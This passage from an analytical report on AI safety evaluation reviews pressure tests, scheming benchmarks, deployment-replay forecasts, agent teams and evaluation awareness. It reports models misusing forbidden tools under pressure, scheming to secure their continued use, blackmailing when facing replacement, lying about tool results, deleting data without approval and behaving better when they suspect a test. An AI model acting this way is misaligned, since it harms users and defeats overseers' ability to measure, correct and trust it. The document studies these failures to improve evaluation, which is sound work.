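One harsh scenario can't show how behaviour changes with pressure, because it tests only one level. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) varies the pressure in steps. It gives an agent a task and two tools that could complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and explain the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and the agent learns that it didn't cause the error.

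If the agent gives up or runs out of its 12 turns without using the harmful tool, it receives a message that increases the pressure. There are 12 such messages. In the time-pressure version, the deadline shrinks from more than six months to less than an hour. The sender also changes, from an automated system to senior executives or board members. The run stops when the agent uses the harmful tool or gets past the last message without using it.

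Across 12 models, the average share of runs with misuse was 18.6% before any pressure and 46.9% by the end. The average conceals large differences between models:

| Model | Misuse with no pressure | Misuse by the highest pressure | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 3.4 |
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 4.8 |
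| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 9.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 21 |

The two Gemini models had almost identical results under high pressure, but without pressure one misused the tool ten times as often as the other. Using a single conversion factor to predict behaviour without pressure from behaviour under high pressure would therefore be badly wrong for most of these models. Even the results without pressure don't describe ordinary use, where safe tools usually work.

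The curves also have different shapes. Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly reached its final rate by the fourth level, so the next eight levels added little. GPT-4o's rate rose in a nearly straight line. But the levels have an order and no unit, so even a straight line has no physical meaning.

There is a further difficulty with the curves. Each one counts every run that has failed so far, so it can't fall, and it would probably rise even if pressure had no effect. An agent that reaches the last level has had 13 rounds in which to misbehave instead of one. Suppose GPT-4o had the same independent 4.7% chance of misuse in every round. The share of runs with misuse after 13 rounds would be

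1 − (1 − 0.047)¹³ = 46.5%

The actual figure was 46.1%. The same calculation gives 38% for Claude Sonnet 4, three times the actual rate, and 39% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, half the actual rate. Something in the later rounds must therefore have made Gemini 2.0 Flash more likely to misbehave, possibly the threats or the repeated failures of the safe tool.

This calculation exaggerates the effect of repetition because some scenarios are more tempting than others and the most tempting ones drop out early. Sehwag and colleagues also found that misuse often came immediately after a pressure message, which suggests that the messages contributed to the misuse. To measure how much they contributed, researchers would need a comparison group of agents that got the same number of rounds and errors but no added pressure.

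Renaming a tool affected some models more than adding pressure did. Sehwag and colleagues gave the harmful tool a harmless-sounding name but kept its function and the warnings about it the same. Under the full sequence of pressure, the new name raised o4-mini's misuse rate from 15.8% to 59.3%. With the original name, the pressure had raised the rate only from 7.8% to 15.8%. An evaluator who graded the pressure perfectly would still have got a different result with different tool names.

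### Jumps and reversals

An agent's behaviour in a test can depend more on whether it has an explicit goal than on whether it is under pressure. *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026) used 400 scenarios in which pressure and an explicit long-term goal, such as ensuring the agent's own continued use, could be switched on or off separately. With both off, an automated monitor classed 22% to 32% of runs as scheming. Pressure alone added only 2 to 8.5 percentage points. The goal alone raised the rate to between 74% and 81% in four models, and adding pressure then changed little.

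These rates don't estimate how common scheming is, because Ruan and colleagues kept a scenario only if at least one model had schemed in a trial version that included a goal and a hint. The 22% to 32% may also include many false alarms from the monitor. Against human labels, the monitor missed no cases, and its accuracy and precision (the share of flagged runs that humans also labelled as scheming) were both 83.03%. This is possible only if it didn't correctly clear a single run in the sample, so the comparison gives no evidence that it can recognise innocent behaviour.

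More pressure can also reduce misbehaviour. *GAIN* (2026) tested how people and models decide when following a norm conflicts with a goal. A personal incentive roughly doubled the rate at which people broke the norm, from 10.9% to 20.1%, but models broke it less often with the incentive than without it. GPT-5, GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss did so in only 0.6% to 4.0% of cases with the incentive, and the rate fell even for Gemma 3 and Qwen-3, which were more willing to break norms. The researchers suggest that training discourages self-serving behaviour. A crude incentive may also make a model suspect a test. Either way, an evaluator who assumed that the incentive made the test harsher, and took the low rate with it as an upper limit on the rate without it, would have been too optimistic. In Broadwater's tests, raising the sampling temperature also reduced misbehaviour by GPT-OSS.

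In *MemeEconomy* (Sakib, Haque and colleagues, 2026), agents earned points by choosing internet memes to post, some of them harmful. When an agent had to hit a target to stay in the game, all ten models chose harmful memes more often, by an average of 14.8 percentage points. The increase was there from the first round and did not build gradually as losses accumulated. When the researchers removed the agent's own stake by having it advise a client, harmful choices rose by an average of 9.1 points in the three models tested.

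The survival rule also changed the agents' written reasoning. Without the threat of elimination, GPT-5.1 mentioned harm or risk every time it chose a harmful meme. Under the threat, it did so in only 43% of such choices. The researchers measured this with a list of words, and what a model writes may not show how it reached its decision. Still, a safeguard that looks for these mentions would flag a smaller share of harmful choices under the threat.

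The most orderly results concern a simpler kind of pressure, from users who dispute a model's answer. *Correction or Manipulation?* (2026) measured how often GPT-6 Luna Pro gave way:

| Type of pressure | User wrong | User right |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.7% | 4.8% |
| Appeal to authority | 5.3% | 55.5% |
| Citation | 14.0% | 69.7% |
| Persistence | 21.3% | 82.8% |

The model gave way more under pressure whether or not it should have. A standard measure from psychology, d′, separates this willingness from the ability to tell good objections from bad ones:

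d′ = z(H) − z(F)

The measure d′ = z(H) − z(F) describes how well the model distinguishes cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong. H is the rate at which the model gives way when the user is right, and F is the rate when the user is wrong. The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. In the three pressured conditions, d′ stayed between 1.6 and 1.7. The pressures seem to have made the model more willing to give way, whether or not the user was right, while its ability to tell the difference stayed about the same.

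That regularity did not extend to the neutral condition, where d′ was only 0.7. If d′ had stayed at 1.7, the model would have given way to a wrong user about 0.04% of the time instead of 0.7%. The 0.7% is itself uncertain, with an interval from 0 to 2%, because so few failures occurred. The relation therefore fails, or at least cannot be checked, in the condition closest to ordinary use.

Better experiments could separate some of these effects. *Diagnostic Foundation for Evaluating LLMs' Research Integrity as Co-Scientists* (2026) proposes running each task on the same data without pressure and then under two kinds of pressure, each at two intensities. This would show whether intensity matters within one kind of pressure, but two intensities and a baseline would reveal little about the shape of the curve relating intensity to behaviour.

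### How to turn an intensified test into a rate

An evaluator can avoid needing a scale of pressure by making dangerous situations more frequent, but not more severe, and then correcting for the extra frequency. This method is called importance sampling.

Suppose a situation occurs in 1 of every 10,000 uses. The evaluator includes it in 1 of every 10 test runs, and the system fails in 20% of the runs that contain it and never fails otherwise. The raw failure rate in the test is 20% of 1/10, or 2%. In use, it is 20% of 1/10,000, or 0.002%. A million uses would therefore produce roughly 20 failures, rather than the 20,000 expected from the raw test rate.

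The general formula gives each test run a weight:

failure rate in use = average over test runs of [failure × p(x)/q(x)]

Here x is the situation in the run, p(x) is how often it occurs in use and q(x) is how often it occurs in the test. "Failure" is 1 if the system failed and 0 if it didn't. In the example, the weight is (1/10,000)/(1/10), or 0.001. Multiplying the raw rate of 2% by 0.001 gives 0.002%.

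To see 100 failures, the evaluator would need about 5 million runs at the natural rate but only 5,000 in the intensified test. This thousandfold speedup requires knowing p(x), the situation's natural frequency, but doesn't require a guess about how stress affects the system. If the true frequency could be ten times higher or lower than 1 in 10,000, the overall failure rate could be anywhere from 0.0002% to 0.02%. More tests would measure the 20% failure rate within the situation more precisely but would not narrow that range.

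The method also assumes that the system fails as often in the test version of the situation as in the versions that occur naturally. Each situation that could cause a failure in use must also have some chance of appearing in the test, because the estimate leaves out any situation that never appears, however dangerous it is.

### Self-driving cars, where the weights were known

Serious crashes are so rare that a self-driving car might need hundreds of millions of miles of ordinary driving to show that it is as safe as a human driver. In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (*Nature*, 2023), Feng, Sun and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the miles needed. They used recorded traffic to build a simulation in which other vehicles slow down, speed up and change lanes as often as they do on real roads. Then they trained a neural network to choose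 moments when one nearby vehicle should do something dangerous, such as cutting in, while the rest of the traffic behaved normally.

Since the researchers controlled the simulation, they knew the probability of every manoeuvre both in ordinary driving and in the test. If a driver would ordinarily have a 1 in 1,000 chance of cutting in at a particular moment, and the test raises it to 1 in 10, that moment contributes a factor of 0.01. The weight for a drive is the product of these factors over all its moments.

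On a simulated two-lane highway, the car crashed in 0.32% of the intensified drives, about 20,000 times the rate of about 0.000016% in the ordinary ones. After weighting, the rates for each type of crash agreed within the precision of the experiment. Estimating the crash rate to within 30% took 190 million short drives in the ordinary simulation and about 91,000 in the intensified one. When a real car was tested in virtual traffic on two test tracks, 156 tests were enough on one track and 117 on the other, instead of more than 20 million on each.

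One version of the training raised the raw crash rate but led to an underestimate of the true rate. This can happen when a test concentrates on some routes to a crash and rarely samples others. As with the Comet's overpressured fuselage, the harsher test made the system look safer than it was.

The agreement shows that the weights correctly undid the intensification, but it doesn't test whether the simulation matches real roads, because the "ordinary" driving was also simulated. Feng and colleagues varied only the road layout and the other vehicles, leaving out factors such as weather. Michigan Engineering (2023) quotes Feng as expecting the approach to also help validate medical robots and aerospace systems.

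### Without the weights

Researchers have also applied importance sampling to language models, but for a narrower purpose. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) estimates how often a model will produce a particular token (a word or part of a word) when its inputs come from a specified distribution. It tests its methods on tokens so rare that ordinary sampling would produce them less than once on average. Two of the methods draw inputs that are more likely to produce the token, then reweight the results. This works because the researchers can calculate p(x), the probability of each input under the specified distribution.

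A developer has no such formula for the requests a model will receive next year. The exact blackmail story will almost certainly never occur, so its weight is practically zero. The developer could estimate the frequency of a broader class, such as an agent reading that its company plans to replace it, which may be fairly common. But the developer would also need the model's failure rate in typical cases of that class, and the blackmail story is not typical because it removes every acceptable alternative. Hopman and colleagues' results in realistic settings suggest that the typical rate could be close to zero.

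For a forecast, uncertainty about how often a comparable situation arises matters far more than the difference between models that blackmail in 79% and in 96% of runs. Those rates differ by a factor of 1.2, while estimates of the situation's frequency could easily differ by a factor of 1,000. Attackers complicate the estimate further. Once they know which situation makes a model misbehave, they can create it on purpose, so its frequency depends partly on how often they choose to do so.

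Without weights, a failure under pressure shows that the model can behave this way, and developers can vary the scenario to find out what triggers the behaviour. The jump in misuse after Sehwag and colleagues renamed a tool is useful because it points to a specific weakness in some models: a tool's name affects their behaviour more than an explicit warning about what the tool does. A developer can train against that weakness and then test with new names and new tasks, since a model that has only learned to avoid the original scenario would pass a repeat of it.

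A failure can be worth fixing even when its frequency is unknown, especially if it would do great harm or an attacker could trigger it. But engineers have wasted money removing failures that occurred only in the laboratory, and AI developers may do the same. Extrapolating from success under pressure requires as much caution as extrapolating from failure. In *GAIN*, models broke norms less often when researchers offered them a personal gain, so a model that follows the rules when offered a gain in a test may still break them when offered nothing.

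## Do pre-release results hold when users, tools and settings differ from the test?

Developers can't use a pressure test to estimate how often a model will fail after release unless they know how often comparable situations arise. They can instead test the model on a representative sample of real user requests, which already reflects how often each kind of request occurs. The resulting failure rate is still a forecast, because users, tools and settings after release may differ from those in the test.

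### Equal scores, different behaviour

Machine-learning researchers usually judge a model on held-out data, which come from the same source as the training data but aren't used in training. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) showed that models with equal scores on held-out data can perform differently under stress tests. The paper called the cause underspecification, meaning that many different models fit the data equally well and the developer can't tell from a good score which of them training has produced.

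Suppose two models for reading chest X-rays are both right 95% of the time on held-out images from one hospital. One has learned to recognise diseased tissue, while the other relies partly on recognising the portable scanner that the hospital uses for its sickest patients. More held-out images from that hospital wouldn't reveal the difference, but the models' scores would diverge at a hospital that uses its scanners differently.

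Test results for a language model can fail to hold when only the language changes. In *Safety That Does Not Transfer* (2026), all six models gave competent medical answers in English, but in the smaller models that clinics with few resources can run, that competence did not carry over to a second language. The study covers only 128 responses, one pair of languages and one leading model, so it shows that the problem can occur but not reliably how often. The paper recommends evaluating the class of model that people will use, in the language they will use.

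### An update that passed its checks

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a failure that ordinary users noticed within days. On 24 April 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, began rolling out an update to its GPT-4o model that made it sycophantic. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

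The pre-release checks had mostly looked good, as had an A/B test in which OpenAI measured how a small number of users responded to the new version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but none of the release checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this the wrong decision.

The A/B test used real people with real requests, so artificial conditions can't explain the miss. A likelier explanation is that the test and the training shared a bias. The update added a training reward for replies that users marked with a thumbs-up, and the A/B test also used thumbs-up ratings as one of its measures. If people like being agreed with, the training makes the model more agreeable, and this then shows up as an improvement in the test.

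OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may together have been enough to cause the problem. This resembles the solar backsheets, which cracked under a combination of stresses. But OpenAI did evaluate the combined update before releasing it, though it had no measure of the behaviour that the combination produced.

### Replaying real conversations

A year later, OpenAI researchers published one of the few field checks of AI safety forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, replayed the openings of real past conversations through a model that users had not yet met. This deployment simulation has five steps:

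1. The researchers draw a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. They keep each conversation up to that message and discard the rest.
2. The new model writes the next reply, in a setting as close as possible to the real product.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has been tracking.
4. The researchers fix the grading instructions for each kind of misbehaviour and count how often it occurs. That rate is the forecast.
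5. After release, they apply the same grading to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Nothing in this test is harsher than use, and the model sees few signs of a test, since the conversations are real.

The main forecasts were for GPT-5.4 Thinking, based on users' conversations with its predecessor, GPT-5.2. They covered 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as hate or help with violent crime, and most of the others were kinds of deception, such as inventing facts or lying about what a tool had returned. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies. To check the forecasts, the researchers graded about 700,000 conversations from 12 to 26 March 2026.

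The team publicly registered its forecasts on 6 March, before the release. It then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The team therefore made the revised forecasts without seeing the results, but they came too late for a developer to use in deciding whether to release the model.

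### How the forecasts compared with what happened

The examples below give rates per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

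The rate of lying about tools roughly tripled from one model to the next, and the simulation predicted almost exactly that. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted a steep fall, but the rate more than tripled, to 21 times the forecast.

Williams and colleagues compared their simulation method with OpenAI's "challenging prompts", which are real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave and which cover nine kinds of disallowed content. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), the real rate of a behaviour changed at least 1.5-fold in 13 cases. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for the challenging prompts.

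Only four of these 13 cases concern GPT-5.4. The researchers worked out the other nine from releases whose outcomes already existed. The two methods disagreed in five cases, and the simulation was right in all five. Three of the five concerned extremism. No model had failed the challenging prompts for that behaviour, so the prompts couldn't show which model was worse and predicted no change. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, the simulation was right 8 times and the challenging prompts 9 times, which is close to guessing.

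Across 60 forecasts, 20 for each release, forecast and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because some behaviours are more than a hundred times as common as others, and any method that ranks the common ones above the rare ones will score well. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation calculated from the published rates is about 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 if GPT-5.2's rates are reused as the forecast.

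Simulating deployment and assuming that nothing changes also have similar typical errors. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases. For GPT-5.4, the median is about 1.5 for both methods. Five of the simulation's 20 forecasts were off by more than a factor of two, and all five were too low, which is the dangerous direction.

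In a formal comparison, the researchers scored each forecast with

loss = −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

Here p is the forecast rate, N is the number of replies they graded and K is the number that showed the behaviour. The loss is lowest when p equals the true share, K/N. They had predicted that the simulation would have a lower average loss than either assuming no change or extrapolating from the challenging prompts. Each p-value in the table is the probability of an advantage at least as large as the one observed if the two methods being compared were equally good.

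| Version of the forecasts | Better than "no change" | Better than challenging prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | 11 of 20 behaviours (p = 0.64) | 7 of 9 (p = 0.13) |
| 20 April, outcomes unseen | 12 of 20 (p = 0.20) | 8 of 9 (p = 0.006) |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 (p = 0.66) | 6 of 9 (p = 0.047) |

The researchers found and corrected two mistakes after seeing the outcomes. One had made forecasts from the challenging prompts look worse than they were, and the other had done the same to the assumption of no change. Williams and colleagues say the final result against the challenging prompts should not count as confirmation, although its p-value is below the usual threshold of 0.05. The forecasts as they stood before the release did not clearly beat either alternative.

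This loss gives more weight to common behaviours, so a 2.5-fold error on fabricated facts raised the simulation's loss more than the 21-fold error on calculator hacking did. It also cancelled all the gain from the simulation's good forecast of lying about tools. A developer who worries most about rare but serious behaviour might reasonably prefer another score.

Williams and colleagues point out that the simulation did better on the changes that mattered. Its predictions were more accurate than assuming no change for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed at least 1.5-fold, but for only 3 of the other 9. However, assuming no change is easy to beat when the change is large, and a developer doesn't know before the release which behaviours will change that much.

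A developer has to start from the forecast, and eight of the 20 forecasts implied a change of at least 1.5-fold from GPT-5.2's real rates. Five of the eight were right about the direction. In the other three (harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking), the forecast implied a fall but the rate rose.

Comparing one simulation with the other avoids one of these three mistakes. The simulation underestimated harassment for both models, giving 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, against real rates of 56.0 and 63.4. Comparing the two simulated rates cancels much of this shared error and correctly suggests little change. Williams and colleagues judged the direction of change this way.

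On this evidence, deployment simulation is useful for warning developers that a behaviour will become more common, but unreliable for estimating how much its frequency will change. At least once, it gave warning that a behaviour was about to triple, which a developer could never predict by assuming no change. But a forecast that a behaviour will become rarer is weak reassurance.

### Where the errors came from

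A forecast from replayed conversations can fail because the test environment differs from the real product, or because users' conversations change after the release. To separate these causes, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The total error is then the product of two ratios:

forecast / actual = (forecast / replay of new conversations) × (replay of new conversations / actual)

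Both ratios compare a model with itself, but the first varies only the conversations, while the second keeps the mix of conversations the same and varies only the test environment. Each ratio therefore measures the effect of one change, and the two effects can partly cancel.

The environment caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for at least a factor of 8 in the 21-fold miss on calculator hacking. The researchers suspect that the main fault was a difference between the software that generated the test replies and the software that serves users, and they say they have since corrected it. A behaviour involving a browser would plausibly be sensitive to such a difference.

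This is encouraging, because engineers can improve an environment more easily than they can predict what users will type. A developer can also look for the problem in advance by replaying the current model's conversations through that same model and checking whether the replay reproduces its known rates. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the safety report published with that model, describes such a check on its predecessor, GPT-5.4. The replayed rates still differed from the known ones, and OpenAI called the method experimental and its estimates sometimes significantly biased.

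The error from changed conversations may not stay small, however, because it comes from a switch between two similar models within a few months. Old conversations contain no requests for abilities that aren't yet available to users, and Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't cover a large jump in what a model can do.

The actual rates also changed during deployment, and for a typical behaviour they varied more from week to week for one model than from one model to the next. The difference between models was larger only for the behaviours that varied most. OpenAI changed its standing instructions to the models during these periods, which may explain part of the variation. A deployed model therefore has no single failure rate for a forecast to match. GPT-5.4's outcomes come from two weeks soon after its release, and the methods might have ranked differently in a later fortnight.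 The researchers now think they should have replayed only the most recent conversations.

The field check used the same grader to produce the forecasts and the outcomes, so if the grader misses half of all fabricated facts in both, the two rates can still agree. The grader relies largely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that reasoning may be less revealing in future models. The check also left out business customers, conversations with attached files and users who don't let OpenAI learn from their data.

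### Harms that the replay can't contain

The simulation can find only what occurs in the sample. OpenAI says the simulation can't measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling for rare failures, but it can't help with a danger that no past conversation contains.

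The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has a similar limit. It found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations, so the researchers concluded that no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of replies. This assumes that the audit never misses a kind that appears at least ten times. The main evidence for that assumption is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The audit would have found it before that release, but calculator hacking was fairly common and the researchers already knew about it.

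Sycophancy would have been harder to detect, because the 20 tracked behaviours include encouraging unhealthy dependence and reinforcing delusions, but not flattery in general. A simulation in April 2025 would have caught the problem with the GPT-4o update only if the audit had treated agreeable replies as a problem.

### When the model uses tools

The replay method works better for a chatbot than for an agent that edits files and sends requests over a network. An agent's run may involve hundreds of tool calls, each depending on the state of other systems at that moment. Developers can rarely restore that state, and they can't let an unreleased model act on live systems because it might do the damage that the test is meant to predict.

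Williams and colleagues used a language model to simulate tool responses, starting from about 120,000 runs of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, by OpenAI employees. The simulator could consult the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses, and read-only versions of network services. A judge, also a language model, then had to identify the real run in a pair containing one real and one simulated run. The judge mistook the simulated run for the real one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had none of these aids and 49.5% of the time when it had all of them, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

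A judge's failure to tell simulated runs from real ones is reassuring, but it doesn't prove that a model misbehaves equally often in both. More direct evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's own coding tasks, where it misbehaved about as often as in real use. The simulation is less certain for a new model, because the original run helps most when the new model makes the same tool calls as the old one, and helps less the more their actions differ.

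OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a later use of the method on 54,218 internal coding tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, compared with 73 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a 53% reduction, but with so few flags the true figure could be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. The monitor flagged Astra more often than Sol for searching for passwords and other credentials. The judge mistook Astra's simulated runs for real ones 42.6% of the time, so these simulations were somewhat easier to recognise than the earlier ones. OpenAI treats the result as a signal about internal use, not a direct measure of safety for customers, who use the model differently.

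### Public conversations as a substitute

Outside evaluators can't replay OpenAI's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) tested WildChat as a substitute.

WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share. The researchers replayed about 100,000 of them through recent OpenAI models and compared the results with real rates of misbehaviour.

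The old WildChat conversations were still informative. In Williams and colleagues' comparison, their average error was a factor of 2.44, against 1.75 for recent private conversations, and they correctly identified the better of two models 64% of the time. With these conversations, GPT-5.1 also showed calculator hacking at a rate similar to the real one, although the models in the original conversations did not show this behavior.

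Sheahan and Carroll report a correlation of 0.65 between predicted and real rates, but the errors were about 37 times as large for six behaviours connected with longer tasks and tools, including lying about tools and claiming to have finished work, as for the rest. About two-thirds of the conversations in the WildChat sample had at most two user messages, so the sample contains little of the work people now give to agents.

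They also used WildChat to rank models from several developers. For the 11 models that appear in both rankings, the order almost matched that from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes scenarios. This could mean that behaviour in ordinary conversations reveals something about high-stakes behaviour. Sheahan and Carroll suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall scores partly reflect ordinary faults such as invented facts. The agreement between the two tests does not show that either predicts behaviour in deployment.

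### From one agent to a team

These forecasts all concern a single model working alone. Developers also combine agents into teams, and a team can behave badly even if each agent in it behaves well. Engineers face a similar problem when they try to predict how a whole system will perform from tests of its components.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares a single agent with a team of nine agents running on the same model and given the same tasks. In the team, one agent managed the project and divided the work among eight programmer agents. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treating a patient costs $4,000, discharging one costs $500, and a missed case is fatal. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000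 or less.

Nobody can meet both goals. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Catching 27 of them costs at least

(27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445 per patient

A program that stays within $1,000 can treat only 14 patients, so it misses at least half the cases. The agents had to choose between lives and money, and the teams tended to favor money.

The teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer cases than the single agent's with Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five Anthropic models in the study. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, building a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, and the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. A test of a single agent therefore doesn't show how a team will behave, and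 neither does a test of the team on a different task.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave problems to each other. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, less likely to notice that it missed patients, and less likely to fix it if they did notice. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 percentage points across the five models, but shrank to 4 points among runs that were alike in these three respects.

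That comparison suggests a cause but can't prove it. The model that labelled the agents' behaviour had access to each run's outcome, which may have influenced its labels, although it had to support them with quotations. For the recommender, the same three behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only with Opus 4.7.

The attempts to close the gap are stronger evidence because the researchers changed the teams and measured the effect. Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped only some of the models. The most reliable fix was to put one agent in charge of the whole program's safety, with permission to change anyone's code, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements before dividing up the work.

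These results come only from Claude models, on tasks with deliberately incompatible goals. They show how teams settle a conflict between safety and cost, but not how often teams cause harm in ordinary work. Srinivasan and colleagues also treat the single agent's choice as the standard, though a hospital with a fixed budget might choose differently. Even the best remedy left an 8-point gap with Opus 4.6 on the recommender, so a company using it would still need to test its own team on its own tasks.

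## What happens to the prediction when a model can recognise a test?

Unlike steel or rubber, a language model can break the fifth validity condition by reacting to being tested. The text of a test may reveal to the model that it is being tested. If the model then behaves better, the evaluator measures only that better behaviour, and a larger or more precise test of the same kind doesn't fix this.

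### A car that detected its test

Volkswagen's diesel software is the best-known engineering precedent. The US Environmental Protection Agency described it in a notice of violation of 18 September 2015. Regulators measured emissions on rollers in a laboratory, where the car followed a fixed sequence of speeds. The software tracked the steering wheel's position, the car's speed, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. When these matched the official test, the emission controls worked fully. On the road the controls were less effective, and the cars emitted 10 to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides, depending on the kind of driving.

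Repeating the official test would have given the same clean result. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by measuring the exhaust of cars on the road.

A language model can learn during training both to tell tests from ordinary requests and to respond to them differently, without a deliberately programmed switch like the one in Volkswagen's software.

### Telling, saying and acting

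Evaluation awareness is a model's ability or tendency to recognise that it is being tested. The term covers several behaviours that researchers measure separately: identifying a test when asked, mentioning it unprompted in written reasoning, and acting differently because of it. Only the last of these directly biases a prediction.

A little algebra shows why. Let M_test be how often the model misbehaves when it takes its situation for a test, and M_use how often it does so when it takes the same situation for real. R_test is the share of test runs that it takes for tests, and R_use is the share of real uses that it mistakes for tests. Each overall rate is a weighted average of M_test and M_use, and subtracting one from the other gives

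rate in use − rate in test = (R_test − R_use) × (M_use − M_test)

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the cases it thinks are real and 0.01% of the cases it thinks are tests. If it recognises every test and mistakes 5% of real uses for tests, the evaluator will measure a rate of 0.01%, while the rate in real use will be about 0.95%. The two rates will match if the model behaves the same whether or not it suspects a test, however good it is at spotting them, or if it suspects a test equally often in both settings.

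Williams and colleagues, who tried to forecast misbehaviour by replaying real conversations, also measured how often GPT-5.2 showed signs of awareness that it was being tested or overseen. They gave a finished transcript to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether it came from real use or a test. They used a second monitor to detect reasoning in which the model said it was in an alignment test, and a third to detect any reasoning about the oversight process, such as what a grader would reward.

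| Source of the transcripts | Labelled a test when asked | Mentioned an alignment test | Reasoned about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated traffic | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming a task's scoring) | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a coding test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.2 correctly labelled between 98.9% and 100% of the transcripts across the traditional tests. It seems to have relied mainly on obvious features of the format, such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mislabelled often involved school assignments or users trying out the model's abilities.

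These figures measure what a careful reader can tell from a finished transcript, which may be more than the model noticed while working. In eight of the 15 scheming tests, GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test, although the copy that read the transcripts identified nearly all of them.

The 61.9% also depends heavily on one large test of whether the model would sabotage a safety evaluation. That test supplied about 6,000 of the 10,000 scheming runs, and GPT-5.2 reasoned about oversight in 96% of them. Weighting the 15 tests equally lowers the average to about 18%. The median test has a rate of 5%, and even that is more than 40 times the rate in real traffic.

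### Whether recognition changes behaviour

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of one model with different safeguards, describes a case in which recognising a test may have shaped a decision. Mythos 5 found that a machine was about to fill a prescription for ten times the normal dose of warfarin, a blood thinner. In its reasoning, the model called this "a classic agentic safety test" and considered what the correct behaviour for the test would be. It decided to alert someone rather than intervene itself. But it might have done the same without suspecting a test, so a transcript like this can't show whether the suspicion caused the decision.

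Experiments can test whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour by varying that awareness while keeping the task the same. In 2025, Schoen and colleagues did this in a study of training meant to stop models from scheming. They edited the models' written reasoning to add or remove statements about being tested. The models took covert actions less often when their reasoning treated the situation as a test, and *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites this result as evidence that such reasoning affects how often they do so. If anti-scheming training also makes a model quicker to suspect a test, part of the improvement that evaluators measure may not carry over to ordinary use.

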